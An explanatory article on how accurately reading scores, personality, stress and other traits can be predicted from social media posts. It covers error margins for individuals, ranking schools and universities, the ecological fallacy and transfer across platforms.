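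More text doesn't make every method more accurate. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), language models answered a personality questionnaire as if they were a particular user, based on that user's posts. Giving the models more posts did not systematically reduce the error.

### The margin of error for one student

A correlation describes how well the model does across many people. To see what it means for one student, it helps to turn it into points on the PISA scale. The typical error of the best possible prediction is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − r²). With PISA's standard deviation of 100, that gives:

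| | Typical error | 95% range | In years of schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average | 100 points | ±196 points | ±4.9 |
| r = 0.42 (whole panel) | 91 points | ±178 points | ±4.4 |
| r = 0.54 (20 posts) | 84 points | ±165 points | ±4.1 |
| r = 0.61 (estimated ceiling) | 79 points | ±155 points | ±3.9 |

For a student with 20 posts whose predicted score is higher than about 84% of other students' predictions, the best estimate is 554 points, or 54 above the average. The 95% range runs from 389 (Level 1) to 719 (Level 6), so the prediction rules out only the lowest scores.

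The ranges would be slightly narrower for Russian students, because the shares NCES gives for Russia fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 89 points. The typical errors would fall to about 81 points for the whole panel and 75 with 20 posts. A 95% range would still extend more than three and a half years of schooling in each direction.

These errors also assume that the predictions have been rescaled, because the model's raw output is not on the right scale. Smirnov trained the model on single posts, so its predictions stay close to the average, and averaging the predictions for 20 posts brings the result closer still. If λ is about 0.15, the averages for students with 20 posts would have a standard deviation of only about 10 points, compared with 54 for the best predictions. Anyone who took the raw output as a PISA score would be off by about 95 points, hardly better than guessing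 the average. The order of the students, the correlation and the AUC would be unaffected. To get usable scores, a researcher would have to rescale the predictions with a second small regression, fitted to students whose real scores are available.

Some of the remaining error comes from random error in individual PISA scores, and some may come from changes in a student's reading between the test in 2012 and a post in 2017. But knowing this doesn't make the prediction more useful for judging how well a particular student reads.

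### Picking out strong and weak readers

Many practical uses only require the model to sort people into groups, not give each person a score. For example, a university might want to find strong readers, or a tutoring programme weak ones. The result then depends on how common each group is.

If the predictions for the weakest and the strongest students form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.937 means that the centres of the curves are about 2.2 standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between them would then classify about 86% of each group correctly, not 94%, even with all other students left out.

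Among 1,000 Russian students, about 223 would read below Level 2 and 46 at Level 5 or above. If the model were tested on only these 269, it would place about 40 of the 46 strong readers above the cut-off, but also 31 of the weak ones. More than four in ten of the students it picked as strong would therefore read below Level 2. It would be right for 86% of the 269 students, only slightly better than the 83% it would get by calling them all weak.

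A real school also contains the other 731 students. With a correlation of 0.54, nearly half of them would score above the same cut-off:

| Actual reading level | Students | Above the cut-off | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below Level 2 | 223 | 31 | 192 |
| Levels 2 to 4 | 731 | 347 | 384 |
| Levels 5 and 6 | 46 | 40 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 418 | 582 |

Fewer than one in ten students above the cut-off would be strong readers by PISA's definition. About a third of those below it would be weak readers, compared with 22% of all students.

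A stricter cut-off gives better results. If a university took only the 46 students with the highest predictions, about 12 of them would really be at Level 5 or above. A random choice of 46 would include about two, so the model is clearly useful, but the university would still be wrong about three in four of the students it chose and would miss 34 of the 46 it was looking for. Weak readers are easier to find because there are more of them. Of the 223 students with the lowest predictions, about 107 would be below Level 2, compared with about 50 in a random selection. A programme that offered extra help to all 223 would reach nearly half of the students who needed it, and its mistakes would do little harm. The same error rate would be much harder to justify if the prediction decided who got a university place.

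All these figures assume students with about 20 posts or more. For people who post less, the model would do worse.

HSE University's article quotes Smirnov as saying of tracking students' progress, "I don't mean at the individual level". But a later HSE University article, *AI Can Predict Student Academic Performance Based on Social Media Subscriptions*, suggests that universities could use such predictions to identify talented applicants and that employers could use them in recruiting. It describes another team's study of the VK subscriptions of 4,445 students and says that algorithms can accurately identify both strong and struggling students, but gives no accuracy figure. Without knowing what share of the selected students turn out to be strong, nobody could judge whether the method is fit for either purpose.

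### Personality and other traits

A correlation of 0.42 is good by the standards of this field. Most comparable research concerns personality, usually the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) reported average correlations of 0.29 to 0.40, and syntheses published since then have found no improvement. Marengo and Montag (2020), in *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, put the average for Facebook data at 0.34 and concluded that such predictions were not accurate enough for assessing people. Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues (2021), in *Can personality traits be measured by analyzing written language?*, looked only at written text and found averages between 0.26 and 0.30. Hinds and Joinson (2024),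 in *Digital data and personality*, combined 534 results from 42 studies of computer prediction and found an average of 0.30. They also found that human judges agreed better with people's own questionnaire answers, with correlations from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness, but the human figures come from a separate set of studies, so the comparison is indirect.

Averages like these mix careful studies with careless ones. Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, reviewed 220 papers and found that only 44 clearly reported using separate data to train a model, choose its settings and test it. Without that separation, overfitting can inflate the results. Some of those 44 reported results in forms that could not be compared, and the review kept 24. Among these, the highest credible correlations for the five traits were between 0.42 and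 0.48. Two different questionnaires for the same trait usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9.

Smirnov's predictions are about as accurate as those in the best credible personality studies. One reason may be that a PISA test measures reading more reliably than a short questionnaire measures personality. Another is that reading skill directly affects writing, through vocabulary and spelling. Ability tests are a closer comparison. Novikov and colleagues accepted studies in which predictions from social-network profiles or subscriptions correlated with intelligence at 0.27 to 0.39 and with vocabulary at 0.41 to 0.53. They warn that there are too few vocabulary results to set a benchmark.

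Accuracy figures like the 94% are also common in the personality literature. Novikov and colleagues found that 96 of 218 papers reported "accuracy", and 40 of those reported no other measure. Some papers used the word for measures other than the share of correct predictions. Others dropped people with middling scores before testing, as Smirnov's comparison of extremes did, which makes any model look better. When researchers keep everyone and split them into a higher and a lower half, even a correlation of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of only about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

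Mental health predictions are in a similar range. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (2025) lists earlier results from Facebook status updates: 0.39 for depression severity among 1,000 people, and 0.20 to 0.30 for well-being among 2,198. For personality, one study of 1,943 people reached 0.54 to 0.63, but a study of more than 70,000 found 0.28 to 0.42. For a diagnosis of depression in medical records, the AUC was 0.72 among 683 people. The estimate for a single VK post by a very weak or very strong reader is the same, but predicting a diagnosis is harder, because people with and without one may be much more alike than students five years of schooling apart.

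For researchers who want to use a predicted trait in place of a measured one, Novikov and colleagues cite a recommendation to avoid substitutes that correlate with the original at less than 0.5. Smirnov's model is below this threshold for the panel as a whole and just above it for students with 20 posts. Even a substitute above the threshold can correlate differently with other variables than the original does. If the model's errors depend on family background, for example, the predicted reading score could correlate more strongly with parents' income than the measured score does.

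Accuracy may also vary between demographic groups. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* notes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated personality from Facebook posts more accurately for some groups than for others. Smirnov reported one correlation for the whole panel, so we can't tell from the study whether the model works equally well for boys and girls, or for students in Moscow and in small towns.

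## Why are schools and universities easier to rank than people?

A model that is typically wrong by more than 80 points about one student can still put universities in roughly the right order. Smirnov tested this on VK users outside the panel, including 38,833 from 914 schools in Saint Petersburg, Samara and Tomsk, and 115,804 from the 100 largest universities in Russia. These users had no available PISA scores, but every school leaver in Russia must take the Unified State Examination (USE), and average results are available for each school's graduates and each university's admitted students.

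VK lets programs request lists of users who name a given school or university in their profiles. Smirnov downloaded these users' public posts, about 1.1 million from the schools and 6.5 million from the universities, and scored them with the trained model unchanged. Each institution's predicted score was the average of its users' predicted scores.

According to HSE University, the predicted and actual averages correlated at 0.49 to 0.60 for the schools, depending on the city, and at 0.83 for the universities. The predictions therefore explained 24% to 36% of the variation between schools in a city and 69% of the variation between universities. They explained 18% of the variation between individual students in the panel.

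This test was harder than cross-validation in some ways, because the users had not volunteered for a study and the exam was different. The model still predicted PISA reading scores, and Smirnov assumed that the USE measures much the same ability. But the platform, language and country stayed the same, and the word vectors came from VK, so success here doesn't show that the model would work elsewhere. Smirnov's test on tweets addresses that separately. This test also compared institutions instead of people, which makes a high correlation much easier to get.

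Schools can be ranked to some extent without using anything their pupils wrote. In an earlier study, *Schools are segregated by educational outcomes in the digital space*, Smirnov (2019) linked 590 Saint Petersburg schools through the VK friendships of their 15-year-old pupils. Schools with more links to other schools had better USE results, with a correlation of 0.49, partly because selective schools draw pupils from all over the city. This correlation is as high as the lowest of the text model's three city correlations.

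### Random errors shrink in a large group

Suppose pupils' real scores average 520 points at one school and 480 at another, a gap of one year of schooling. Estimating the gap first requires rescaling the model's predictions so that one extra point of real score goes with one extra point of prediction on average. If real scores have a standard deviation of 100 and correlate with the predictions at 0.42, the rescaled predictions have a standard deviation of 100 / 0.42, or about 240 points. That spread combines the model's errors with real differences between pupils, and it makes the prediction for a single pupil almost useless for estimating the school's average.

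With more pupils, overestimates and underestimates offset each other. As long as the errors are unrelated, the typical error of an average over n pupils is 240 / √n:

| Pupils scored at each school | Typical error of a school's average | Chance of putting the better school first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 points | 55% |
| 10 | 76 points | 65% |
| 42 (average for Smirnov's schools) | 37 points | 78% |
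| 1,158 (average for Smirnov's universities) | 7 points | over 99.9% |

Nothing about the model improves from the top row to the bottom. It is just as wrong about each pupil.

HSE University attributes the higher correlation for universities to the larger amount of data, which fits the table. It also fits Smirnov's finding that predictions from VK posts became much less accurate with only the 2,836 university users who had linked a Twitter account, or about 28 per university. Selection probably matters too. Russian universities admit most students on their USE scores, so average scores differ more between universities than between ordinary schools in one city.

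### Shared errors do not shrink

Now suppose that the strongest readers at the better school keep their profiles private, so that the pupils whose posts are visible average 470 instead of 520. With 42 pupils from each school, the model would put the wrong school first about 58% of the time. With 1,158 it would do so about 84% of the time, because the extra data only makes the estimate of the visible pupils' average more precise. If the visible pupils were 50 points below the true average at both schools, the ranking would be unaffected, because bias distorts a ranking only when it differs between institutions.

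Errors of this kind probably account for most of what the model misses about universities. If the universities' true averages had a standard deviation of 40 points, a random error of 7 points would still allow a correlation of about 0.98, but the actual correlation was 0.83. The 0.98 figure assumes that every university had about the average number of users. Even with 200 users each, the correlation could reach 0.92. The rest of the gap must come from problems that more posts would not fix, such as differences between the two exams or in who posts publicly.

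The most obvious shared error is fake profiles. Smirnov excluded Moscow State University because it is a default choice for bots and fake accounts. Even after filtering, VK had roughly ten times as many profiles for a given year group as the university had students. Smirnov had to drop Saint Petersburg's School No. 1 from the friendship study for the same reason, since more than 1,000 users per year group claimed to attend it. An average over those profiles would be very precise, but it would not describe the actual students.

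The filter removes anyone who has no VK friends from the same institution. Smirnov, Sivak and Kozmina (*In Search of Lost Profiles*, 2016) checked this rule against the register of a Moscow school with 766 pupils. On VK, 908 users aged 18 or under claimed to be at the school. Of the 458 who had no friends there, only four were real pupils. The filter presumably fails for Moscow State University because so many fake accounts claim to study there that they can easily be friends with each other.

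The Moscow study also found that 69% of real pupils did not name their school on their profile, so a search by school name misses them. The omission seems harmless at this school, where these pupils had an average mark of 3.77, against 3.80 for all pupils found on VK. The researchers also checked a university with 15,757 students, where the 7% they could not find on VK had slightly lower marks than the rest (7.13 against 7.34). These numbers are reassuring, but they come from one school and one university, and they concern who has a profile, not who writes public posts.

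Researchers who know how a sample differs from the population can try to correct for it by giving more weight to underrepresented people, as pollsters routinely do. Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, tried this on Twitter users in US counties, whose median age they estimated at 22.1, compared with 39.3 in the census. The standard methods did not improve predictions of county health and often made them worse. This was partly because the researchers had to estimate each user's age, income and education from their tweets, and such estimates cluster too closely around the average, and partly because some groups had hardly any users. Versions adapted to these problems raised R² by 17.8% on average across four outcomes.

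### Averaging people instead of posts

The averaging method also matters. Smirnov averaged each user's posts before averaging the users, so a pupil with 500 posts counted as much as a pupil with five. Many earlier studies of regions had pooled all the text instead.

Giorgi, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2018), in *The Remarkable Benefit of User-Level Aggregation for Lexical-based Population-Level Predictions*, compared three ways of combining tweets from up to 2,041 US counties. One counted how often each word occurred per tweet in the county. Another pooled all the county's words and calculated each word's share. The last calculated each user's word shares and then averaged the users. In each case, the researchers trained a regression on some counties and tested it on the others, with these correlations:

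| Method | Income | Education | Life satisfaction | Heart disease deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tweets | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Pool all words | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Average over users | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Giorgi and colleagues found the same order when they used one year at a time. For heart disease deaths in 2012, the correlations were 0.58 when they averaged over users, 0.52 when they pooled words and 0.50 when they averaged over tweets. For 2013, the correlations were 0.63, 0.58 and 0.54.

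The main reason is a small number of accounts that post enormous amounts, many of them organisations or bots. If a county had 99 residents who posted 50 tweets each and one automated account that posted 5,000, the automated account would supply about half of the tweets but count for only 1% of an average over users. When Giorgi and colleagues removed everyone with more than 500 tweets, the pooled method's correlation for income rose from 0.73 to 0.81, almost the same as with averaging over users. Removing them did not improve the results of averaging over users, so heavy posters are harmless, and may even be useful, if they can't dominate the county's average.

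The gains depend on plenty of data. With a tenth of the tweets, averaging over users was no longer clearly better than pooling everything, partly because it left out people with fewer than 30 tweets. Accuracy also generally rose as the researchers required more users per county, but the number of counties fell from 2,153 with at least ten users to 626 with at least 1,000. *Mapping Language Literacy At Scale* (2023), which estimates regional literacy from public Facebook posts, makes a similar trade-off. It also averages per user first, and it reports no estimate for groups with fewer than 1,000 active users, to maintain accuracy and protect privacy.

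### The ecological fallacy

The model could still be poor at judging individual students even though its correlation for universities is so high. Inferring facts about individuals from a pattern among groups is called the ecological fallacy.

An extreme case shows why the inference fails. Suppose a model detects only which university a student attends, perhaps from the names of buildings and lecturers, and gives every student that university's average score. It would rank universities perfectly, with a correlation of 1, but could not tell which of two students at the same university reads better. Yet if a fifth of the variation in scores lay between universities, its predictions would still correlate with individual students' scores at 0.45 across the whole country, higher than the 0.42 of Smirnov's model.

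Smirnov's model is unlikely to be this extreme, but much of what it detects could still be the kind of school or family a student comes from, and both the 0.42 and the 0.83 are consistent with that. The correlation among students at the same school would be the relevant measure, but Smirnov doesn't report it.

Text-based estimates of well-being can match survey results much more closely for groups than for individuals. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) applied several text methods to 1,208 US counties and to 2,321 Facebook users who had answered the same survey questions. The best method, a model trained directly on counties, correlated with the counties' survey averages at 0.51 to 0.64. For individuals, the machine-learning methods correlated with survey answers at below 0.25.

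Use of words from LIWC's positive-emotion category correlated negatively with life satisfaction across counties (−0.21) but slightly positively with well-being across individuals (0.04). The category includes "lol" and "love", which people write more often in poorer counties, especially in the South. Removing three frequent words ("lol", "love" and "good") moved the category's correlation with county happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. Conversely, "taxes" and "mortgages" don't express positive emotion, but at county level they are signs of prosperity. When Jaidka and colleagues controlled for income and education, most of the associations between language and well-being became much weaker.

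The same caution applies to newer work that, like Smirnov's, uses a model trained on individuals to describe places. In *Quantifying generalized trust in individuals and counties using language*, Giorgi, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the posts of 16,487 Facebook users who had answered three questions about trusting other people, then applied it to tweets from 2,041 US counties. Counties with higher estimated trust were healthier and more satisfied with life, but this doesn't show that the more trusting people in those counties were the healthier ones.

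### Measuring what a school adds

Smirnov concedes that predicting a ranking of schools may seem trivial when their exam results are already public, but suggests that the model could help estimate how much schools contribute to their pupils' progress. Good results may only mean that a school admits strong pupils. According to Smirnov, pupils' social and economic background explains 34% to 41% of the variation in Russian schools' average USE scores. To find out what a school contributes, researchers would need to measure the same pupils at least twice, but pupils take the USE only once. Their posts cover many years, so the model could in principle score them at 14 and again at 17, and researchers could look for schools where predictions rise fastest.

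Unlike in a ranking, if a school's visible pupils are unrepresentative in the same way at both dates, the bias cancels out when measuring the change. The effect of a pupil's family background on their writing also cancels out if it stays constant.

But a model that ranks schools correctly at one moment may still be unable to detect learning. This is a serious worry for Smirnov's model because all of a student's posts were labelled with the same 2012 score, whether the student wrote them at 15 or at 21. Training therefore favored words that mark the same person as a strong or weak reader throughout, rather than words that come and go as a student learns. The favored words are the least useful for measuring progress.

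Language on the platform also changes for reasons unrelated to school. In *The Digital Flynn Effect*, Smirnov (2017) analysed nine years of posts by 942,336 VK users from Saint Petersburg, using average word length as a measure of complexity. Fifteen-year-olds in 2016 used longer words than users of any age had in 2008. Among users aged 15 to 23, average word length rose by 0.022 letters with each year of age and by 0.050 letters with each calendar year. A typical pupil's words would therefore become 0.072 letters longer in a year, and more than two thirds of that increase would come from the change across VK as a whole. The biggest jump came between October and November 2010, when VK merged its News Feed and Wall.

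The embedding model doesn't measure word length, but its scores could drift up in a similar way if high-scoring vocabulary became more common. They could also drift down. *The Evolution of Language in Social Media Comments* (2024) found that comments on several platforms had become simpler in vocabulary over the years. Comparing a school's change with that of other schools would remove any drift that affects all of them equally, but not a fashion that reaches some schools earlier, which could easily be mistaken for good teaching.

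The effects researchers would need to detect are also small. With 42 users, a school's average has a random error of about 37 points, nearly a year of schooling. A school that taught its pupils a quarter of a year more than its neighbours would add only 10 points. Following the same pupils would cancel part of the error, because much of what is distinctive about a person's writing stays the same, but researchers would probably still have to combine many year groups to detect the difference.

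Data from pupils who have taken comparable tests at two ages could settle whether the idea works. If each school's predicted scores rose by as much as its measured scores, that would support using the model where no second test exists. Smirnov's validation could not check this, because it compared each institution's predictions with a single exam average.

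## Does the model still work when the same people write on another platform?

Moving a model to a new platform usually changes both the kind of text and the people who write it. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026), for example, models trained on posts about mental health averaging 118 words lost accuracy on Reddit comments, which averaged 14 words, and tweets, which averaged 19. But the three collections also came from different people and had different kinds of labels, so it's unclear how much of the loss the platform caused.

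Following the same people across two platforms solves this problem. A student's reading score or age is the same on both, so any difference in accuracy has to come from the text. Liu and colleagues knew of only a few such comparisons in 2023.

Few people use both platforms and agree to share both accounts, and those who do may be unusual. In *Post or Tweet* (2020), only about a quarter of the sampled Facebook users also supplied Twitter data. People who made more use of Facebook-only features were more likely to have a Twitter account. Studies that compare the same people across platforms therefore measure the effect of the platform well, but only for people active on both.

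### Ranking universities from tweets

VK users can link their other accounts in their profiles. Of the 115,804 university users in Smirnov's validation, 2,836 (2.4%) had linked a Twitter account. Smirnov downloaded their latest tweets and repeated the university test on them with the same model. The same test was impossible for schools, because the Saint Petersburg data contained only 665 Twitter accounts for 601 schools.

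Predictions from tweets explained 26% of the variation in average exam scores between universities, a correlation of about 0.51. Predictions from the same users' VK posts did about equally well. The two kinds of text are similar in form, since 93% of the VK posts in Smirnov's sample would fit into a 280-character tweet.

Smirnov concluded that the model could predict academic performance from tweets as well as from VK posts. The test supports this only for ranking universities. None of the 2,836 users had a PISA score on record, so Smirnov could not check how well the model estimates an individual student's reading score from their tweets.

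The 26% is also far below the 69% for all users, but the average university had only 28 users in this test, compared with 1,158. The formula used above for adding posts can show whether this difference is large enough to explain the fall. With users in place of posts, and squared to give the share of variation explained, it becomes

R²(n) = R²max × nλ / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

Here n is the number of users per university and R²max is the result with unlimited users. λ is now the share of the variation in users' predicted scores that lies between universities, as opposed to between users at the same university. Smirnov doesn't report λ, but the 69% for 1,158 users fixes what the formula gives for 28 users at any value of λ:

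| Share of variation between universities (λ) | Expected R² with 28 users |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 |
| 2% | 0.26 |
| 3% | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.42 |

A share of 2% would account for the whole fall, and that value is plausible. For a model with an individual correlation of 0.42, it would mean that the universities' true averages have a standard deviation of about 34 PISA points, a little less than a year of schooling. But this check is loose, because a correlation across 100 universities is imprecise. The 95% range for the R² of 0.26 is about 0.12 to 0.41, so any share from under 1% to almost 5% would fit.

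The VK posts of the same 2,836 users are stronger evidence. The model was built for VK, but it ranked the universities about as poorly from these posts as from the tweets. The drop in performance must therefore come mainly from the small number of users, or from the kind of user who links a Twitter account.

The test could still have missed a substantial loss of accuracy for individuals. Suppose the model's correlation with reading scores were 0.42 for VK posts and only 0.30 for tweets. By the same formula, the correlation across universities would fall from 0.51 to about 0.40, and 100 universities are too few to distinguish these values reliably. Smirnov notes that the VK and Twitter estimates differ for individual universities, even though the two sets perform similarly overall. Some users may also have posted the same text on both sites, which would make the transfer look easier than it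 is.

### Predicting stress from Facebook posts and tweets

Guntuku, Buffone and colleagues (2018) tested transfer for individuals in *Understanding and Measuring Psychological Stress Using Social Media*. They recruited 601 Americans who had written more than 900 words on both Facebook and Twitter. The participants answered the Perceived Stress Scale, which has ten questions, such as how often in the past month they had felt unable to control the important things in their lives.

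The researchers described each person's writing in two ways. One used the share of words in each of 73 LIWC categories. The other used topics, which a program had found in more than 20 million Facebook status updates. These are the cross-validated correlations between predicted and reported stress:

| Training text | Test text | LIWC categories | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Facebook | 0.29 | 0.31 |
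| Twitter | Twitter | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Facebook | Twitter | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Both | Twitter | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Most of the accuracy that the Facebook model loses on Twitter is lost because tweets contain less information about stress. With topics, the model's correlation falls from 0.31 on Facebook posts to 0.15 on tweets, but a model trained on tweets reaches only 0.18 on tweets. So 0.13 of the 0.16 loss, or about four fifths, would have occurred even with a model trained on Twitter, and the remaining 0.03 is due to the transfer.

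With LIWC categories, the loss is 0.06. None of it seems to come from the transfer, since the Facebook model did as well on tweets (0.23) as the model trained on tweets (0.22).

In general, if S is the source, T the target and r(S→T) the correlation for a model trained on S and tested on T, the loss splits into two parts:

r(S→S) − r(S→T) = [r(S→S) − r(T→T)] + [r(T→T) − r(S→T)]

The first bracket is the difference in how much the two platforms reveal, and the second is the transfer loss. The transfer loss shows how much a new labelled Twitter panel of the same size would improve the predictions, so it is the relevant figure for deciding whether to recruit one. The model's expected accuracy on tweets is r(S→T) itself. Accuracy on Facebook is not a good guide to either quantity.

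Guntuku and colleagues report that performance dropped by 5% when they applied the Facebook models to tweets, and by 50% for topics. The 50% is the fall from the Facebook result of 0.31 to 0.15 on tweets. Compared with the model trained on tweets, the drop for topics would be about 17%. The 5% doesn't match a drop from either baseline, because the LIWC model's 0.23 is about 21% below its Facebook result and about 5% above the result of the model trained on tweets.

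These differences are also small compared with the sampling error, which is about 0.04 for each correlation in a sample of 601 people. With topics, the correlation falls from 0.31 on Facebook to 0.18 on Twitter, a drop large enough to be fairly convincing. The true transfer loss, estimated at 0.03, could easily be zero or twice as large.

Guntuku and colleagues suggest that topics lost more because people express stress in different words on the two platforms, whereas a standard dictionary is stable across both. Topics may also have lost more because a program had derived them from Facebook posts, so they probably describe Twitter vocabulary less well. This would explain why topics did slightly better than LIWC on Facebook but slightly worse on Twitter, even when the model was trained on tweets.

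A third baseline, which used only a participant's age, gender and race, predicted individual stress with a correlation of 0.25. The Facebook model applied to tweets did no better than this. Adding language to the demographic data raised the correlation to 0.33 for Facebook posts but only to 0.26 for tweets.

### Why tweets reveal less

Jaidka, Guntuku and Ungar (2018), in *Facebook versus Twitter*, found that models trained on Facebook posts predicted age, gender, stress and empathy more accurately than models trained on tweets. The two did equally well when trained on the same amount of text, so part of the difference is that people write less on Twitter.

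This fits the pattern in Smirnov's panel, where accuracy more than doubled between one post and 20. In the stress study, Guntuku and colleagues set the same minimum of 900 words for both platforms but did not equalise the amount of text above that. Some of the 0.13 lost with topics on Twitter may therefore reflect shorter records. Researchers could recover part of it by collecting more tweets per person, which is much cheaper than recruiting new participants.

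People also write about different things on the two platforms. Jaidka and colleagues found that users were more likely to mention their family, personal concerns and emotions on Facebook, and presented themselves there in a more "honest" way (the paper's quotation marks). On Twitter, the same people wrote more about their needs, drives and ambitions.

Several of the best signs of stress in Guntuku and colleagues' data are on the Facebook side of this list. Stressed users wrote "I" more often (a correlation of 0.22) and used more words for negative emotion (0.17). Less stressed users wrote "we" more often (−0.18), and they wrote more about friends and about lunches, dinners and church with their families. Someone who mostly tweets about work and ambitions leaves fewer of these signs.

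People may reveal as much about themselves when they write about their ambitions as when they write about family dinners, and the equal accuracy with equal amounts of text suggests that the two platforms were roughly equally informative about the four traits that Jaidka and colleagues studied. But a model trained on Facebook puts its weights on the wrong words for Twitter. Suppose that on Facebook a relaxed user puts 3% of their words into the family category and a stressed user 1%, while on Twitter the figures are 0.3% and 0.1%. The model applies the same weight on both platforms, so the gap that family words create between the two users' scores is a tenth as large on Twitter. Other categories, which may have little to do with stress, then determine who gets the higher score.

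Two platforms can be equally informative about personal attributes even if a model trained on one does badly on the other. To find out whether a model transfers, researchers have to train it on one platform and test it on the other, as Guntuku and colleagues did for stress. The stress study and *Facebook versus Twitter* share three authors and may share participants, so together they are probably weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

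### Facebook posts and text messages

Text messages, unlike tweets and Facebook posts, are private and usually have one reader. Liu and colleagues compared the Facebook posts and text messages of 120 Americans. On Facebook, they used more words for leisure ("fun", "weekend", "play") and positive feelings. In text messages, they used more words such as "ok", "thanks" and "you", often to confirm plans.

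Studies that follow the same people across platforms can lose many participants. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2023), in *Supplemental Materials for Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging*, started with 2,796 survey respondents. Of these, 300 installed an app that recorded what they typed on their phones for 30 days. The researchers then excluded 108 iPhone users, 69 people who had written fewer than 500 words in that time, and three who posted mostly in Spanish.

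The researchers took existing models, which other studies had trained on Facebook posts, and applied them to both kinds of text. They also trained new models on the text messages alone, leaving out one person at a time. The table gives correlations with the participants' own answers, except for gender, where it gives the share of correct predictions:

| Attribute | Existing Facebook model, on Facebook posts | Existing Facebook model, on text messages | New model trained on text messages |
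|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Gender (accuracy) | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Depression | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Stress | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The drops for age and gender were statistically significant, but the other three were not. The paper's title says that the differences between Facebook and text messages "do not impede generalization".

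The age model's predictions had a correlation with true age of 0.86 in its original study, 0.68 on the Facebook posts of these 120 people, and 0.45 on their text messages. So at most 0.23 of the total drop of 0.41 comes from the change of platform. Some of that 0.23 is probably due to the amount of text, since the median participant had written 12,800 words on Facebook and 3,607 in text messages.

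For four of the five attributes, the existing Facebook model also did better on text messages than a new model trained on text messages, although models are usually expected to work best on the platform they were trained on. This is probably because of the difference in sample size. The Facebook depression model was trained on about 28,000 users, and the new one on 119 people. The new gender model was right 74% of the time, hardly better than the roughly 70% it would have scored by labelling everyone female. When so few labelled people are available on the target platform, a model from another platform can be the better choice, even if it is less accurate there than on its original platform.

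### Why 120 people cannot show that there is no difference

When a difference between platforms is not statistically significant, the data are compatible with no difference but may be equally compatible with a large one. For depression, the correlation was 0.36 on Facebook and 0.29 in text messages. With 120 people, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.19 to 0.51 for Facebook and 0.12 to 0.45 for text messages.

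Comparing two estimates for the same people is somewhat more precise than these ranges suggest, because some of the sampling error affects both estimates and cancels out. How much cancels depends on how closely a person's Facebook and text-message estimates agree. If the two estimates correlate at 0.5, which is a guess, the observed loss of 0.07 has a 95% range from a gain of about 0.10 to a loss of about 0.24. The true correlation for text messages could then equal the one for Facebook or be only a third of it.

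Under the same assumption, a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the true correlation fell from 0.36 to about 0.1 or lower. Detecting a drop from 0.36 to 0.29 with the same reliability would have taken about 1,400 people.

Besides the word-based models, Liu and colleagues tested models that predicted depression, life satisfaction and stress from RoBERTa vectors. The depression model's correlation fell by two thirds, from 0.25 on Facebook posts to 0.08 on text messages, but even this difference was not significant. The other two RoBERTa models did about as well on text messages as on Facebook posts, with correlations of 0.31 on both for life satisfaction and 0.21 and 0.23 for stress.

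The drops for age and gender may have been significant only because those models were more accurate to begin with. The age model lost about a third of its correlation. If the word-based depression model had also lost a third, its correlation would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.24, a drop that a study of 120 people would usually fail to detect. All five word-based models did worse on text messages, which is more consistent with a moderate loss in every model than with no loss.

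To support the claim in the title, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how large a loss they could tolerate, such as 0.05, and then show that the whole 95% range lay below it. This takes far more people than finding a large difference.

Liu and colleagues also trained new models on one kind of text and tested them on the other, and these results look surprisingly good. A model trained on text messages predicted depression from Facebook posts at 0.32, compared with 0.09 from text messages. For stress, the figures were 0.38 and 0.12. But the researchers describe holding people out of training only when the training and test text came from the same source. In the tests across sources, the model seems to have been trained on the answers of the same 120 people it was tested on. If so, it could do well by recognising individuals. This mistake is easy to make in a same-user study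 because the two texts look like separate data. Guntuku and colleagues avoided it by testing on people whose scores the model had not seen.

### Scores that shift from one platform to another

All the results so far concern correlations, which don't reveal whether everyone's scores have shifted up or down on the new platform.

Liu and colleagues looked at what pushes the depression estimates up or down on each platform. For each word or other feature f, they calculated

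i(f) = w(f) × [freq_FB(f) − freq_SMS(f)]

where w(f) is the weight of the feature in the depression model and the two frequencies show how common it is on Facebook and in text messages. In a linear model, adding up i(f) over all features gives the average difference between the Facebook and text-message estimates. Words about life events, such as "family", "sick" and "anniversary", mattered more on Facebook. In text messages, it was contractions such as "i'm", "i'll" and "haven't". People use more contractions when they text, whatever their mood, so part of the estimate reflects how people write text messages.

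*VIKI* (Treves, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2025) found large shifts of this kind with a language model. The study compared the LinkedIn and X accounts of 100 software developers who had linked to both from GitHub, a site for sharing code. For each account, the researchers asked Google's Gemini ten times to rate the Big Five traits on a scale from 1 to 5, and averaged the answers.

The developers' average neuroticism score was 1.79 on LinkedIn and 2.91 on X. Conscientiousness was lower on X (3.89 versus 4.33), extraversion was higher (3.98 versus 3.63), and agreeableness was the same. These differences fit what people disclose on each site. People use LinkedIn to impress employers, and none of the developers posted anything offensive there, while 10% of them did on X.

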